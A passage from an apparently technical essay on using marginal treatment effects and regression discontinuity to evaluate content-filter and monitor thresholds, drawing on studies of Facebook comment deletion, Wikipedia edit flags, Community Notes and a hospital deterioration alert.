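Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, built a general framework on this idea. It starts from a model of who gets the intervention. Martinez-Iriarte and Sun (2022), in *Identification and Estimation of Unconditional Policy Effects of an Endogenous Binary Treatment*, set the model out in steps. A person enrols if the benefit, which depends on observed factors Z, is at least as large as an unobserved cost V. We can replace V with its rank among comparable people, U, so that someone with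 U = 0.3 has a higher cost than 30% of them. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the condition for enrolling becomes

$$A = 1 \text{ if } P(Z) \ge U, \text{ and } A = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where A = 1 means that the person gets the intervention. P(Z) is the propensity, the probability of getting it given Z, and U is the person's resistance to it.

The model applies even when cases don't choose their treatment, as with a content filter. Suppose a monitor's alerts go to reviewers at random, and Z is the identity of the reviewer. A strict reviewer who escalates 40% of alerts has a propensity of 0.4, and a lenient one who escalates 20% has a propensity of 0.2. Almost any reviewer would escalate a blatant alert, so its U is close to 0. An alert with a U of 0.3 is escalated only if it reaches the strict reviewer. U is unobserved because the analyst's data don't record it, but it may reflect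 something reviewers can easily see, such as the tone of a conversation.

Let X be the features that the data do record, such as the topic. The marginal treatment effect (MTE) is

$$\text{MTE}(x,u) = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X = x,\ U = u]$$

This is the mean effect of intervening on cases with features x and resistance u. A reviewer whose propensity is exactly u is on the verge of passing these cases.

A filter with a single score fits the same model. Let F(s) be the share of requests scoring s or less. A request's resistance is then 1 − F(s), the share of requests with higher scores, and the propensity is 1 − F(c), the share that the filter blocks. The condition P ≥ U is equivalent to s ≥ c. The marginal effect τ(c) is therefore the point on the MTE curve where u equals the share blocked. Here the operator can calculate each request's resistance from its score.

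### Five averages of one curve

Take an invented example in which all cases have the same recorded features, so x can be left out, and

$$\text{MTE}(u) = 10 - 20u$$

Intervening gains 10 units per case for the least resistant cases and loses 10 per case for the most resistant. The 30% of cases with u up to 0.3 currently get the intervention. Averaging the curve over different ranges of u gives the following effects.

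| Effect | Cases it covers | Range of u | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | All cases | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Effect on the treated | Cases that get the intervention now | 0 to 0.3 | 7 |
| Local average treatment effect (LATE) | Cases that a 30% reviewer escalates and a 20% reviewer passes | 0.2 to 0.3 | 5 |
| Policy-relevant treatment effect (PRTE) | Cases added by expanding from 30% to 40% | 0.3 to 0.4 | 3 |
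| Marginal PRTE (MPRTE) | Cases added by a very small expansion | 0.3 | 4 |

Imbens and Angrist (1994) introduced the LATE in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* as the mean effect on cases whose treatment changes when Z changes from one value to another. One of their examples is the Vietnam-era draft lottery. Comparing lottery numbers measures the effect of military service on men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one, which excludes men who would have volunteered anyway. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) notes that the average effect is the LATE for the widest possible range.

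Heckman and Vytlacil proposed the PRTE because standard averages often fail to answer the question a policymaker has. It is the change in the mean outcome per extra case treated when one specific policy replaces another. Propensities can differ between cases, as they do when several reviewers share the work, so the general formula is

$$\text{PRTE} = \int_0^1 \text{MTE}(u)\,\frac{F_{\text{old}}(u) - F_{\text{new}}(u)}{E[P_{\text{new}}] - E[P_{\text{old}}]}\,du$$

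where F_old(u) and F_new(u) are the shares of cases with a propensity of u or less before and after the change. A case with resistance u changes treatment only if its propensity crosses u, and the numerator is the net share of propensities that do so. The MPRTE, which Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2010), in *Evaluating Marginal Policy Changes and the Average Effect of Treatment for Individuals*, analysed, is the limit of this quantity as the change becomes very small.

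The effect on the treated is also a weighted average when propensities differ. The weight at u is proportional to the share of cases with a propensity above u, so the least resistant cases get the most weight.

If the curve is flat, all five numbers are equal. Heckman and Vytlacil point out that an intervention has a single "effect" only in that case. They report that studies of schooling, job training and migration commonly find curves that aren't flat, although most of that evidence depends on assumptions about the curve's shape.

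### A cost of 5 per intervention

Suppose each intervention in the example costs 5 units. The average effect on the treated is 7, so the policy gains 2 units per intervention after costs, or 60 units per 100 cases. But the marginal effect at 30% is only 4, so the last interventions cost more than they gain. The marginal effect equals the cost where 10 − 20u = 5, so the operator should treat 25% of cases.

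| Share treated | Effect on the treated | Marginal effect | Net gain per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 6 | 60 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 5 | 62.5 |
| 30% | 7 | 4 | 60 |
| 40% | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the operator kept expanding as long as the average benefit exceeded the cost, it would reach 50%, where the policy gains nothing. Relying on average precision is the same mistake. Heckman and Vytlacil use the effect on the treated to help decide whether to keep a programme, but the marginal treatment effect (MTE) to help decide whether to expand it.

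The table also shows that small errors near the best point make little difference. Moving from 30% to 25% gains only 2.5 units per 100 cases, so an operator who is unsure of the marginal effect might reasonably leave the threshold alone. Expanding to 40% because the average looks good would be a much bigger mistake.

### How much of the curve data can reveal

Nobody observes the curve directly, but we can infer parts of it from differences in propensity. If three reviewers receive alerts at random and escalate 20%, 30% and 40% of them, their escalations in the example gain 160, 210 and 240 units per 100 alerts, before costs. The reviewer at 30% makes ten more escalations than the reviewer at 20% and gains 50 more units, or 5 per extra escalation. From 30% to 40%, the gain is 3 per extra escalation. With many reviewers at closely spaced rates, the slope of the mean outcome against the propensity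 would give the MTE at each rate.

These reviewers' decisions provide no evidence about alerts with a resistance above 0.4, because every reviewer passes them. Estimating the average effect over all cases would require some reviewers who escalate almost nothing and others who escalate almost everything, or an assumption about the curve's shape. The effect of a small change at 30% depends only on the curve near 0.3. This is a practical reason to work at the margin, and Carneiro and colleagues conclude that marginal policy effects are "fundamentally easier to identify and to estimate" than conventional averages.

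If the curve is assumed to be a straight line, any two different propensities are enough to estimate all of it, provided the analyst has separate mean outcomes for treated and untreated cases (Ren 2026, *Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs*). This is risky when reviewers have similar rates, as they often do. Ren simulated samples of 2,000 cases with four propensities and a more flexible curve, and the estimates became increasingly volatile as the propensities moved closer together. Standard confidence intervals are often too short in this situation, and the F-test, the usual test for the problem, can miss it. An operator whose reviewers all escalate between 28% and 32% of cases should therefore be wary of any claim about the effect at 60%.

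### Two ways to refuse 1% more

A developer can make a filter slightly stricter in different ways and has to choose one. Suppose a filter refuses 20,000 requests a day. As before, refusing a harmful request gains 100 units and refusing a harmless one loses 1. Just below the threshold, 4% of biology requests are harmful, compared with 0.2% of other requests, perhaps because the classifier is worse at biology.

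The developer could lower the threshold a little for every topic, until refusals rise by 1%, or 200 a day. If 20 of the new refusals are biology requests and 180 are not, the change gains about 61 units on biology and loses about 144 on everything else, for a net loss of 83 units a day. The developer could instead lower the threshold for biology alone until refusals rise by the same 200. If 4% of those are harmful too, this change gains 608 units a day.

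Both changes are marginal and add the same number of refusals, but the newly refused requests differ. *Marginal Interventional Effects* (Zhou and Opacic, 2022) expresses a change's effect as a weighted mean of each group's marginal effect, where a group's weight is its share of the cases the change adds. Biology has a weight of 10% under the general change and 100% under the targeted one. The paper uses the example of college funding, where a uniform tuition subsidy and a means-tested grant attract different students and so can have different effects per extra student.

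A marginal effect is therefore defined only for a specific change. An evaluator who measured effects just below the general threshold would find an average of about −0.4 units per extra refusal. That is a good reason not to lower the threshold for everyone, but a developer who applied the same figure to biology would reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

The same thing can happen when all cases have the same recorded features. Suppose two reviewers handle equal numbers of alerts, one escalating 10% and the other 50%, and the MTE is again 10 − 20u. The marginal effect is 8 for the lenient reviewer and 0 for the strict one. Three policies would each produce slightly more escalations:

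- If both reviewers raise their rates by one percentage point, the extra escalations gain 4 units each on average.
- If both raise their rates by the same proportion, the strict reviewer supplies five-sixths of the extra escalations, and the average gain is 1.3.
- If a minimum rate forces only the lenient reviewer to escalate more, the gain is 8.

Ren similarly compares two policies on declining to charge people with minor offences. One raises every prosecutor's rate of non-prosecution by the same amount, and the other sets a minimum rate.

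In the example, the reviewers could also do better with the same total number of escalations. If both escalated 30% of alerts, the gain would rise from 170 to 210 units per 100 alerts, because the strict reviewer would drop the least useful escalations and the lenient one would add more useful ones.

### Prompts that a model refuses by chance

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on some attempts and answer it on others. In the selection model, the propensity is then the prompt's probability of refusal, and U is the random draw on one attempt. The draw is unrelated to what a refusal would achieve, so the MTE curve for any single prompt is flat. Comparing refused attempts with answered ones can therefore measure the effect of refusal for that prompt.

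The effect still varies between prompts, so an evaluator needs to decide how much each prompt counts. Zhou and Opacic discuss a change that multiplies every case's odds of treatment by the same factor. If the model refuses a prompt with probability q, a small change of this kind raises that probability in proportion to q(1 − q). A prompt that the model refuses half the time gets a weight of 0.25, while one it refuses 1% of the time gets 0.0099, about one twenty-fifth as much. Prompts that the model always refuses or always answers get no weight.

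If retraining made a model more cautious in exactly this way, most of the extra refusals could come from prompts it already refused about half the time or from the much larger number it rarely refused, depending on how many prompts there are of each kind. Real retraining may not follow this pattern at all, because a developer who adds examples of dangerous chemistry will probably change the model's responses to chemistry prompts more than to others.

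### The assumptions behind the model

An analyst can estimate the curve from differences between reviewers only if the reviewers escalate at different rates and receive comparable alerts. Random assignment can make the alerts comparable, but, as Imbens and Angrist stress, it can't guarantee that a reviewer affects outcomes only through the decision to escalate. If strict reviewers also send users harsher warnings, a comparison between reviewers mixes the effect of the warnings with the effect of escalation.

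Each type of case must also include some that get the intervention and some that don't. If every reviewer escalates every alert about nerve agents, there are no unescalated alerts of that type to compare them with.

Predicting the result of a new policy also requires policy invariance, the counterpart of the first condition in Ghosh and Wager's lemma. The policy may change propensities, but at each level of resistance it must not change the mean outcome with the intervention or the mean outcome without it. In Zhou and Opacic's example, policy invariance fails because a college expansion increases competition among graduates and so changes everyone's earnings.

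Monotonicity is the assumption most likely to fail with human reviewers. Imbens and Angrist require that if one reviewer escalates more often than another, the stricter reviewer must escalate every case that the more lenient one would. Heckman and Vytlacil's model includes this condition, because P ≥ U means that all reviewers rank cases in the same order and differ only in their threshold for escalating. The model allows the effects of intervening to vary between cases in almost any way, but it assumes that reviewers agree about which cases are worse.

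For a fixed classifier, moving the threshold always satisfies monotonicity, since a lower threshold blocks everything the higher one did and more. Replacing or retraining the classifier may violate it, because a new version can refuse fewer requests overall and still block some that the old version answered.

Imbens and Angrist describe two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. If admission depends on several criteria, the official who admits more people will probably still reject some whom the other would accept. The same problem can arise in moderation. Suppose 1,000 alerts could go to either of two reviewers, a chemist or a generalist. The chemist would escalate 200 and the generalist 300, and both would escalate the same 100. The chemist's other 100 are subtle questions about synthesis, and escalating them gains 6 units each. The generalist's other 200 contain threatening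 language, and escalating them gains 2 units each.

Each of these escalations does some good. But moving all the alerts from the chemist to the generalist gains 400 units and loses 600, a net loss of 200, while adding 100 escalations. The standard calculation therefore gives an effect of −2 units per extra escalation, and an analyst who assumed monotonicity would conclude that escalating borderline alerts does harm.

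The −2 is still correct as a measure of replacing the chemist with the generalist. Zhou and Opacic define the effect of a policy change per net case added, and they allow some cases to leave the intervention while others enter it. The swap would lose 2 units per net escalation, so an operator considering it should reject it. The figure is not useful for deciding whether both reviewers should escalate more.

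Imbens and Angrist call monotonicity "fundamentally untestable", because each applicant normally meets only one official. AI developers can often check for violations by running two classifiers over the same logged requests, or by sending a sample of alerts to both reviewers without telling either what the other decided. Any alert that the chemist escalates and the generalist passes is direct evidence against monotonicity, though a few such cases may be reviewer mistakes.

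A weaker check doesn't require double review. Heckman and Vytlacil show that their model has testable implications. If alerts are assigned at random and both reviewers rank them the same way, the generalist's 300 escalations should include at least as many genuine synthesis attempts as the chemist's 200, apart from chance variation. If investigations later confirm more among the chemist's, the reviewers don't share a ranking, and the difference in their escalation rates can't identify the marginal cases.

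## Comparing cases just above and just below a threshold

With a threshold of 0.5, a request scoring 0.501 gets a refusal and one scoring 0.499 gets an answer, although the two are probably much alike. Regression discontinuity estimates the marginal effect τ(c) by comparing outcomes just above and just below the threshold. The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the method in 1960 to study how scholarships affected students' career plans.

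### The sharp design

In a sharp design, every case scoring c or more gets the intervention and no other case does. As Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2024), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, explain, the marginal effect is then the jump in mean outcomes at the threshold:

$$\tau(c) = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid s]$$

The term with the downward arrow is the mean outcome as scores approach c from above, where the filter blocks everything. The other term is the mean outcome as scores approach c from below, where the model answers everything.

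The formula, like Ghosh and Wager's lemma, requires mean outcomes with and without blocking to change continuously as the score passes through c. Requests just below c then show what would have happened to those just above it.

This assumption allows requests scoring 0.52 to be more dangerous than those scoring 0.48, as long as the difference shrinks to zero as the scores converge. Some analysts make the stronger assumption that the score is unrelated to outcomes within a small window around the threshold, so they can compare simple averages as in a randomised experiment. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest using this stronger version mainly as a cross-check when scores are continuous.

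Plain averages can mislead. In an invented example, an operator records whether each user sends a confirmed harmful request within the next 30 days.

| Score | What the filter does | Users who later send a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Answers | 3% |
| Just below 0.50 | Answers | 5% |
| Just above 0.50 | Blocks | 4% |
| 0.60 | Blocks | 6% |

At the threshold, the share drops from 5% to 4%, so blocking reduced later harmful requests there by one percentage point. Comparing averages suggests that blocking made users behave worse, because higher-scoring requests come from riskier users. If requests are evenly spread and the share rises in a straight line on each side, it averages 4% for answered requests and 5% for blocked ones.

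Real data are noisier, so analysts fit a line to each side and measure the gap between the lines at c. In one equation,

$$Y = a + \tau A + b(s - c) + d\,A(s - c) + \text{error}$$

where A is 1 for a case at or above the threshold and 0 for one below it. The slope is b below the threshold and b + d above it, and τ is the gap. Cases close to the threshold usually count for more. A common scheme gives each case a weight of 1 − |s − c|/h and ignores cases further than h from the threshold, where h is the bandwidth. With a threshold of 0.5 and a bandwidth of 0.05, a request scoring 0.51 has a weight of 0.8 and one scoring 0.54 has a weight of 0.2.

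A wide bandwidth reduces random error by including more cases, but a straight line may fit them badly, and a curve in the data can then look like a jump. A narrow bandwidth usually makes the line fit better but increases random error because it includes fewer cases. According to *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019), the most common method picks the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error. This still leaves some bias, so Cattaneo and colleagues recommend confidence intervals that correct for it.

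By Ghosh and Wager's lemma, the jump also equals the gain per extra case treated, measured in units of the outcome. In the example, each block prevents 0.01 later offenders. If preventing one offender is worth 100 units and blocking has no other benefit, each block gains 1 unit. In the earlier examples, blocking a harmless request also loses 1 unit, so the threshold is close to its best position if nearly all requests there are harmless.

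### The fuzzy design

Many systems don't follow their thresholds exactly. A second filter may block a request that scores below c, or an exemption for verified biologists may let through one that scores above it. In a fuzzy design, the chance of getting the intervention jumps at c, but by less than the full distance from 0 to 1. The estimate is then a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{jump in the mean outcome at } c}{\text{jump in the share treated at } c}$$

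Suppose the share of requests blocked rises from 10% to 90% at the threshold, and the share of users who offend later falls by one percentage point. Crossing the threshold changes the treatment of only 80% of requests, so the effect per changed request is 1/0.8, or 1.25 percentage points.

That figure is a local average treatment effect. It covers requests that the system blocks if they score above c and answers if they don't, so it doesn't measure the effect for the exempt biologists. It also relies on the same two assumptions as comparisons between reviewers. Crossing the threshold must affect outcomes only through the block, and there must be no requests that the system would answer above the threshold but block below it (monotonicity).

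Interpreting the numerator alone, called the intention-to-treat effect, requires neither assumption. It is the effect of scoring above the threshold, whatever the system then does. An operator who plans to move the threshold and keep all the exemptions can multiply this effect by the number of requests affected to get the total change.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the denominator is small, as it would be if several overlapping filters blocked most of the same requests. Cattaneo and colleagues advise checking the jump in treatment first. They suggest an F-statistic of at least 20, rather than the usual 10, and recommend reporting only the intention-to-treat effects if the jump is weak.

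### Checking for manipulated scores and unlike groups

Nobody can test continuity directly, because nobody sees how blocked requests would have turned out if answered. But it has consequences that an analyst can look for, and *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) reviews the standard checks:

- Count the cases on each side. If users reword a request until it passes, requests will pile up just below the threshold. The people who persist probably differ from those who give up, so the two sides are no longer comparable. The McCrary test looks for a jump in the density of scores.
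- Compare covariates, which are features fixed before the decision, such as the age of the account or the language of the request. They shouldn't jump at the threshold.
- Repeat the analysis on a placebo outcome that the intervention cannot have changed, such as the user's violations in the previous month.
- Repeat it at false thresholds, where nothing happens and there should be no jump.
- Leave out the cases closest to the threshold, which analysts call a donut, and try other bandwidths. A sound estimate shouldn't change much.

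Passing all of these checks doesn't prove the design is valid. Failing the covariate check is serious because, as Cattaneo and colleagues warn, adjusting for covariates can make an estimate more precise but can't repair a design in which the two sides of the threshold differ.

For a chatbot, the most likely problem is that users reword their requests to get them onto the other side of the threshold. One solution is to analyse only each user's first request near the threshold and count later attempts as outcomes. Users who don't know how the classifier will score their first attempt can't choose which side it falls on.

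### Deleting and hiding Facebook comments

Researchers have used the method on several automated systems, but none of them was a chatbot that refuses requests. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), the largest study, used 412 million comments that 1.3 million American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, and other users saw it only if they changed a setting. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the commenter.

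The design was fuzzy, because user reports could get low-scoring comments removed and other systems could leave high-scoring ones up. For each thread and each user, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took the first comment scoring within 0.05 of a threshold, then counted the comments that followed and the interventions against them. This table gives the main results, with the average level just below the deletion threshold for comparison.

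| Group | Later outcome | Level just below | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Interventions | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Deletion, threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Comments | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
| Deletion, first offenders, 7 days | Interventions | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Deletion, first offenders, 7 days | Comments | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
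| Hiding, threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Interventions | – | +0.02 | −0.10 to +0.14 |
| Hiding, first offenders, 7 days | Interventions | – | +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.03 |

Deletion had no detectable effect in longer threads, where the intervals were very wide. In short threads, interventions fell by nearly as much (0.88) when the count excluded the original commenter, so deleting one person's comment changed how other people behaved. An analysis that treated each comment as a separate case would have missed this effect on others.

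Part of the fall in interventions comes from people writing less. In short threads, comments fell by about half and interventions by about three-fifths, so shorter conversations could explain most of the improvement there. The evidence is better for users than for threads. After 28 days, the estimated fall in first offenders' comments had shrunk to 2.0 (interval −10.1 to +6.1), but interventions against them were still down by 0.19, so their comments had become less likely to trigger one. The study measured rule-breaking by what Facebook caught, so some users may have learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed.

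Hiding had no detectable effect, and the interval for short threads excludes any reduction larger than 0.1 interventions, about a tenth of the estimated effect of deletion. This result applies only at the hiding threshold, and the study didn't measure how much hiding reduces the number of people who see a comment.

Comments just below the deletion threshold were hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to lower the threshold slightly, since the newly deleted comments would otherwise be hidden. Deciding whether to moderate at all would require a comparison with comments left up, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that the full effect of deletion may be larger. The estimate also includes the effect of the warning, so a platform that deleted comments silently might get a different result.

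The study passed the usual checks. The density of scores showed no sign of manipulation, small changes in bandwidth made little difference, and none of the 48 placebo estimates, which used outcomes from before the intervention, was statistically significant. But the results don't determine where the threshold should be. In short threads, deletion removed about 14 later comments for each intervention it avoided, and whether that is justified depends on how valuable those comments were.

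### Flagging edits on Wikipedia

A threshold can also trigger an alert to human reviewers and leave the decision to them. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied such a system on 23 language editions of Wikipedia, using data from January 2019 to March 2020. A model called ORES estimated the chance that each edit was damaging, and a tool for volunteer moderators used three thresholds on this estimate to mark edits as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging. They measured whether another user reverted (undid) the edit within 48 hours.

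For each threshold, TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits scoring within 0.03 of it. Their estimates for English Wikipedia imply the figures in the last column.

| Flag | Reverted just below | Reverted just above | Flags per extra revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.7% | 17.3% | 9 |
| Likely damaging | 25% | 47% | 4.5 |
| Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% | 13 |

The highest flag produced the fewest extra reverts per flag, because people were already reverting most edits near that threshold without it. Moderators would probably still have called it the most accurate flag, since most of those edits were bad enough to revert. The flag's own effect may be even smaller than the jump in reverts suggests, because on some editions the jump also includes automatic reverts by bots that used the same threshold.

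More reverts are an improvement only if the edits deserved them. As a rough measure of mistakes, the study counted contested reverts, meaning those that a third user then undid. Among edits by people without an account, the contested share of reverts fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold. These shares are hard to compare directly because the flag changed which edits were reverted. Multiplying them by the revert rates avoids this problem by giving contested reverts as a share of all these users' edits. The revert rate rose from 33.5% to 50.2%, so contested reverts rose from about 10 to 14 per 1,000 edits. About 4 of the 167 extra reverts per 1,000 edits were therefore contested, or 2.3%. By this measure the extra reverts were at least as sound as the others, although a bad revert that nobody noticed would count as a good one.

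The flags also changed who got reverted. Near the "likely damaging" threshold, moderators reverted 33.5% of unflagged edits by people without accounts and 15.5% of those by registered users. For flagged edits, the rates were 50.2% and 44.5%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 6. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, however, the flags widened the gap between registered users without a profile page and those with one, from about 2 points to 11. An operator who wants to know how a threshold affects different groups therefore needs to estimate the jump for each group separately.

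### Publishing Community Notes on X

The checks matter most when they find a problem, as they did in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). Users of X write notes to correct misleading posts, and an algorithm scores each note for helpfulness, giving more credit for support from people who usually disagree with each other. X publishes notes that score above 0.4. The paper uses notes from January 2024 to June 2026 to test whether people whose first note was published were more likely to write another.

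A note's score changes as ratings come in. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues did not have the computing power to reconstruct every past score, so they used final scores. Some notes with final scores below 0.4 had been public earlier, which made the design fuzzy. They also found more notes than expected between 0.39 and 0.40, and 78% of these had been published at some point. This was because a published note can slip to 0.39 without losing its status. They left out all notes within 0.01 of the threshold.

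Publication raised the chance of a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, from a base of about 69%, but the effect was not significant (95% interval −3.3 to +23.5). A simpler model gave an estimate of 3.3 points, also not significant. At false thresholds of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45, the estimates were small and not significant, as expected where no real threshold exists.

This null result is much weaker than the one for hiding Facebook comments. The interval includes both a slight discouragement and a large encouragement, so the study can't show that publication makes no difference. The use of final scores is also a problem, because publication exposes a note to more readers, whose ratings can then move its score. Publication may therefore have influenced which side of the threshold a note ended up on, and the donut may not fix this.

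### A hospital alert at a score of 65

The closest parallel to an AI monitor comes from medicine. The Epic Deterioration Index uses 31 clinical measurements to score hospital patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, with higher scores for those more likely to become critically ill. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated an alert based on this score in four units at Stanford Hospital in 2021 and 2022. When a patient's score reached 65, the system alerted the nurse and the doctor, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist.

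Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold of 65. At the threshold, the alert reduced the chance of an escalation by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). An escalation meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. If this estimate is right, the alert prevented about one escalation for every ten times it was sent.

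The density of scores, patients' ages and their other illnesses showed no jump at a score of 65. Escalations also showed no jump there before the alert was in use, when the same analysis gave an estimate of +2.7 points (interval −3.7 to +9.1). But the main result is fragile. Its interval includes zero when the bandwidth is wider than 9 points, and the estimated effect on deaths was −0.4 points (interval −6.4 to +5.6). The outcome also depends partly on decisions by the staff who received the alert. A meeting at the bedside might replace a call to the rapid response team without making the patient healthier.

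Another study from the same year seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the same score. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six early warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. They found no threshold at which the Epic score offered a favourable trade-off between alerts and detected deteriorations. A threshold of 41 would have flagged 33.5% of stays and detected 82% of deteriorations, while a threshold of 65 would have detected only 30%. A rival score, eCART, would have detected 84% while flagging only 20.3% of stays. The authors' affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART.

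Both findings can be true because they concern different choices. Edelson and colleagues compared the Epic score with other scores, which is what a hospital needs when choosing one. A hospital that already has the Epic score and is deciding whether to change the threshold slightly needs the comparison Gallo and colleagues made, between an alert and no alert for patients scoring about 65. A score can miss 70% of deteriorations and still identify some patients who benefit from a checklist.

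Better detection doesn't guarantee better outcomes either. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether these scores identify patients whose decline the staff haven't already noticed. If eCART's extra detections were mostly patients the nurses were already worried about, alerts based on it might prevent fewer escalations than its accuracy suggests. Request filters have the same problem when they block requests the model would have refused anyway.

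Stanford's result therefore supports keeping the alert, and perhaps lowering the threshold a little if the meetings don't take too much time. It doesn't show that the Epic score is a good choice. To show that, a hospital would have to compare patients' outcomes under alerts from two different scores.

### What an operator needs to log

These studies ran into trouble whenever a record was missing. An operator who wants to use the method on a filter or a monitor should log the following for every case near the threshold:

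- the score that the system used at the time, unrounded, and the version of the classifier
- the threshold in force at that moment
- what the system did, including blocks and exemptions that had nothing to do with the score
- any other action that the same score triggers, such as a warning
- features of the user and the request from before the decision
- an identifier that links later attempts by the same user
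- outcomes, measured in the same way and over the same period on both sides

TeBlunthuis and colleagues could run their analysis because the Wikimedia Foundation had kept the original scores. They had to reconstruct the thresholds from server logs and old configuration files, since these had changed over time and differed between languages. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues couldn't use a sharp design because they didn't have the original scores. At Stanford, the database mixed real alerts with silent test alerts that no nurse saw, and it didn't show which patients were ineligible because they were receiving comfort care only. Gallo and colleagues kept both groups of patients in the analysis, which probably made the alert look less effective than it was.

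Outcomes on both sides of the threshold are the hardest thing for an AI developer to obtain. If reviewers read only the requests that the filter blocks, the operator has no outcomes from just below the threshold to compare with those from just above. It is better to give reviewers a random sample of requests from both sides, perhaps drawn from those scoring within 0.05 of the threshold, without showing them the scores.

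The operator needs more than labels to learn what the block changed. For blocked requests, the operator needs to know whether the user gave up, reworded the question or got the answer through another account. For answered requests, someone has to judge whether the answer was useful and whether it contained anything dangerous. Keeping these records intrudes on users' privacy, which is a reason to collect them only for a narrow band of scores.

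### Guards that score almost everything 0 or 1

The method needs plenty of cases near the threshold, and some AI classifiers produce hardly any. Several recent guard models, which screen requests or answers for harm, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined one of these and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1.

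With a guard like that, a million requests would produce about 2,000 intermediate scores. If those were evenly spread between 0 and 1, only 200 would fall within 0.05 of a given threshold. The estimates for short Facebook threads had fairly wide intervals even with more than 190,000 threads.

Moving the threshold would also achieve very little, because so few requests would be treated differently. The operator can realistically keep the guard, replace it or retrain it, and knowing the marginal effect at 0.5 helps little with any of these decisions. Averaging the guard's verdicts over several attempts wouldn't smooth out the scores much either, because when Na had the guard reason afresh about the same text, its verdict changed only 2.5% of the time.

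Na tested only one reasoning guard, so others may behave differently. The same paper presents an alternative, ResponseGuard, which produces a score in a single step without writing out any reasoning. Its scores are spread more smoothly and fairly well calibrated, with an average error of 4.3 percentage points. It was slightly more accurate than the reasoning guard at judging answers (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 77.3 against 76.6) but less accurate at judging requests (75.9 against 78.7). A developer who wants to measure marginal effects could reasonably prefer the smoother guard for screening answers, since it is no less accurate there.

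A similar problem arises when human reviewers rate cases from 1 to 5. If the threshold is 4, the nearest untreated cases are all rated 3, and no narrower comparison is possible. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest treating the cases rated 3 and 4 as if chance had decided which rating each received. That may be plausible for exam marks recorded to two decimal places, but it is much less plausible for a five-point scale on which a 4 is supposed to mean something worse than a 3.

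### Harms too rare to count

Regression discontinuity fails completely when the harm that matters is very rare. Suppose one request in ten million near the threshold would lead to a serious harm if the model answered it. Among a million answered requests just below the threshold, the expected number of harms is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.1$$

There is about a 90% chance that none of the allowed requests just below the threshold leads to harm. A million blocked requests just above it will probably show no harm either, whether the filter prevents every harm or has no effect, so comparing the two groups probably won't show the operator whether the filter works.

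Finding no harm in a million answered requests would show, with 95% confidence, only that the harm rate is below about three in a million, which is 30 times the assumed rate. If each harm is counted as a loss of 10 million units, the expected benefit of blocking a request could be anywhere from 0 to 30 units. The true benefit in this example is 1 unit, the same as the loss from blocking a harmless request. The data are therefore compatible with both lowering the threshold and raising it.

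More data would eventually help. If the filter prevents every harm and the two sides have equal numbers of requests, five harms, all on the answered side, might convince the operator, since chance alone would produce that split only once in 32 times. The operator would need 50 million answered requests close to the threshold to expect five harms. At 10,000 a day, collecting them would take almost 14 years. During that time, the operator would have to leave the classifier and the threshold unchanged and let five serious harms happen.

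Operators can measure a more common outcome instead, as the older studies did. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, counted comments, although Facebook's policy on violence and incitement exists to prevent offline harm. For a biology filter, experts could judge whether answers just below the threshold contain usable instructions, since usable answers would be far more common than attacks. The jump at the threshold would then show how many usable answers the filter prevents. To turn that into a value for blocking, the operator would still need to estimate how often a usable answer leads to an attack, which can't be done with data from around the threshold.

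## Using chance refusals and differences between reviewers

Many decisions have no recorded score, so analysts can't study them with regression discontinuity. A chatbot that declines a request because of its training has no recorded threshold, and a human reviewer who suspends an account may log only the decision. Analysts can often use chance variation instead. The chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it might have answered the same request on another attempt, and the suspended account might have gone to a more lenient reviewer.

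### One prompt, refused nine times and answered once

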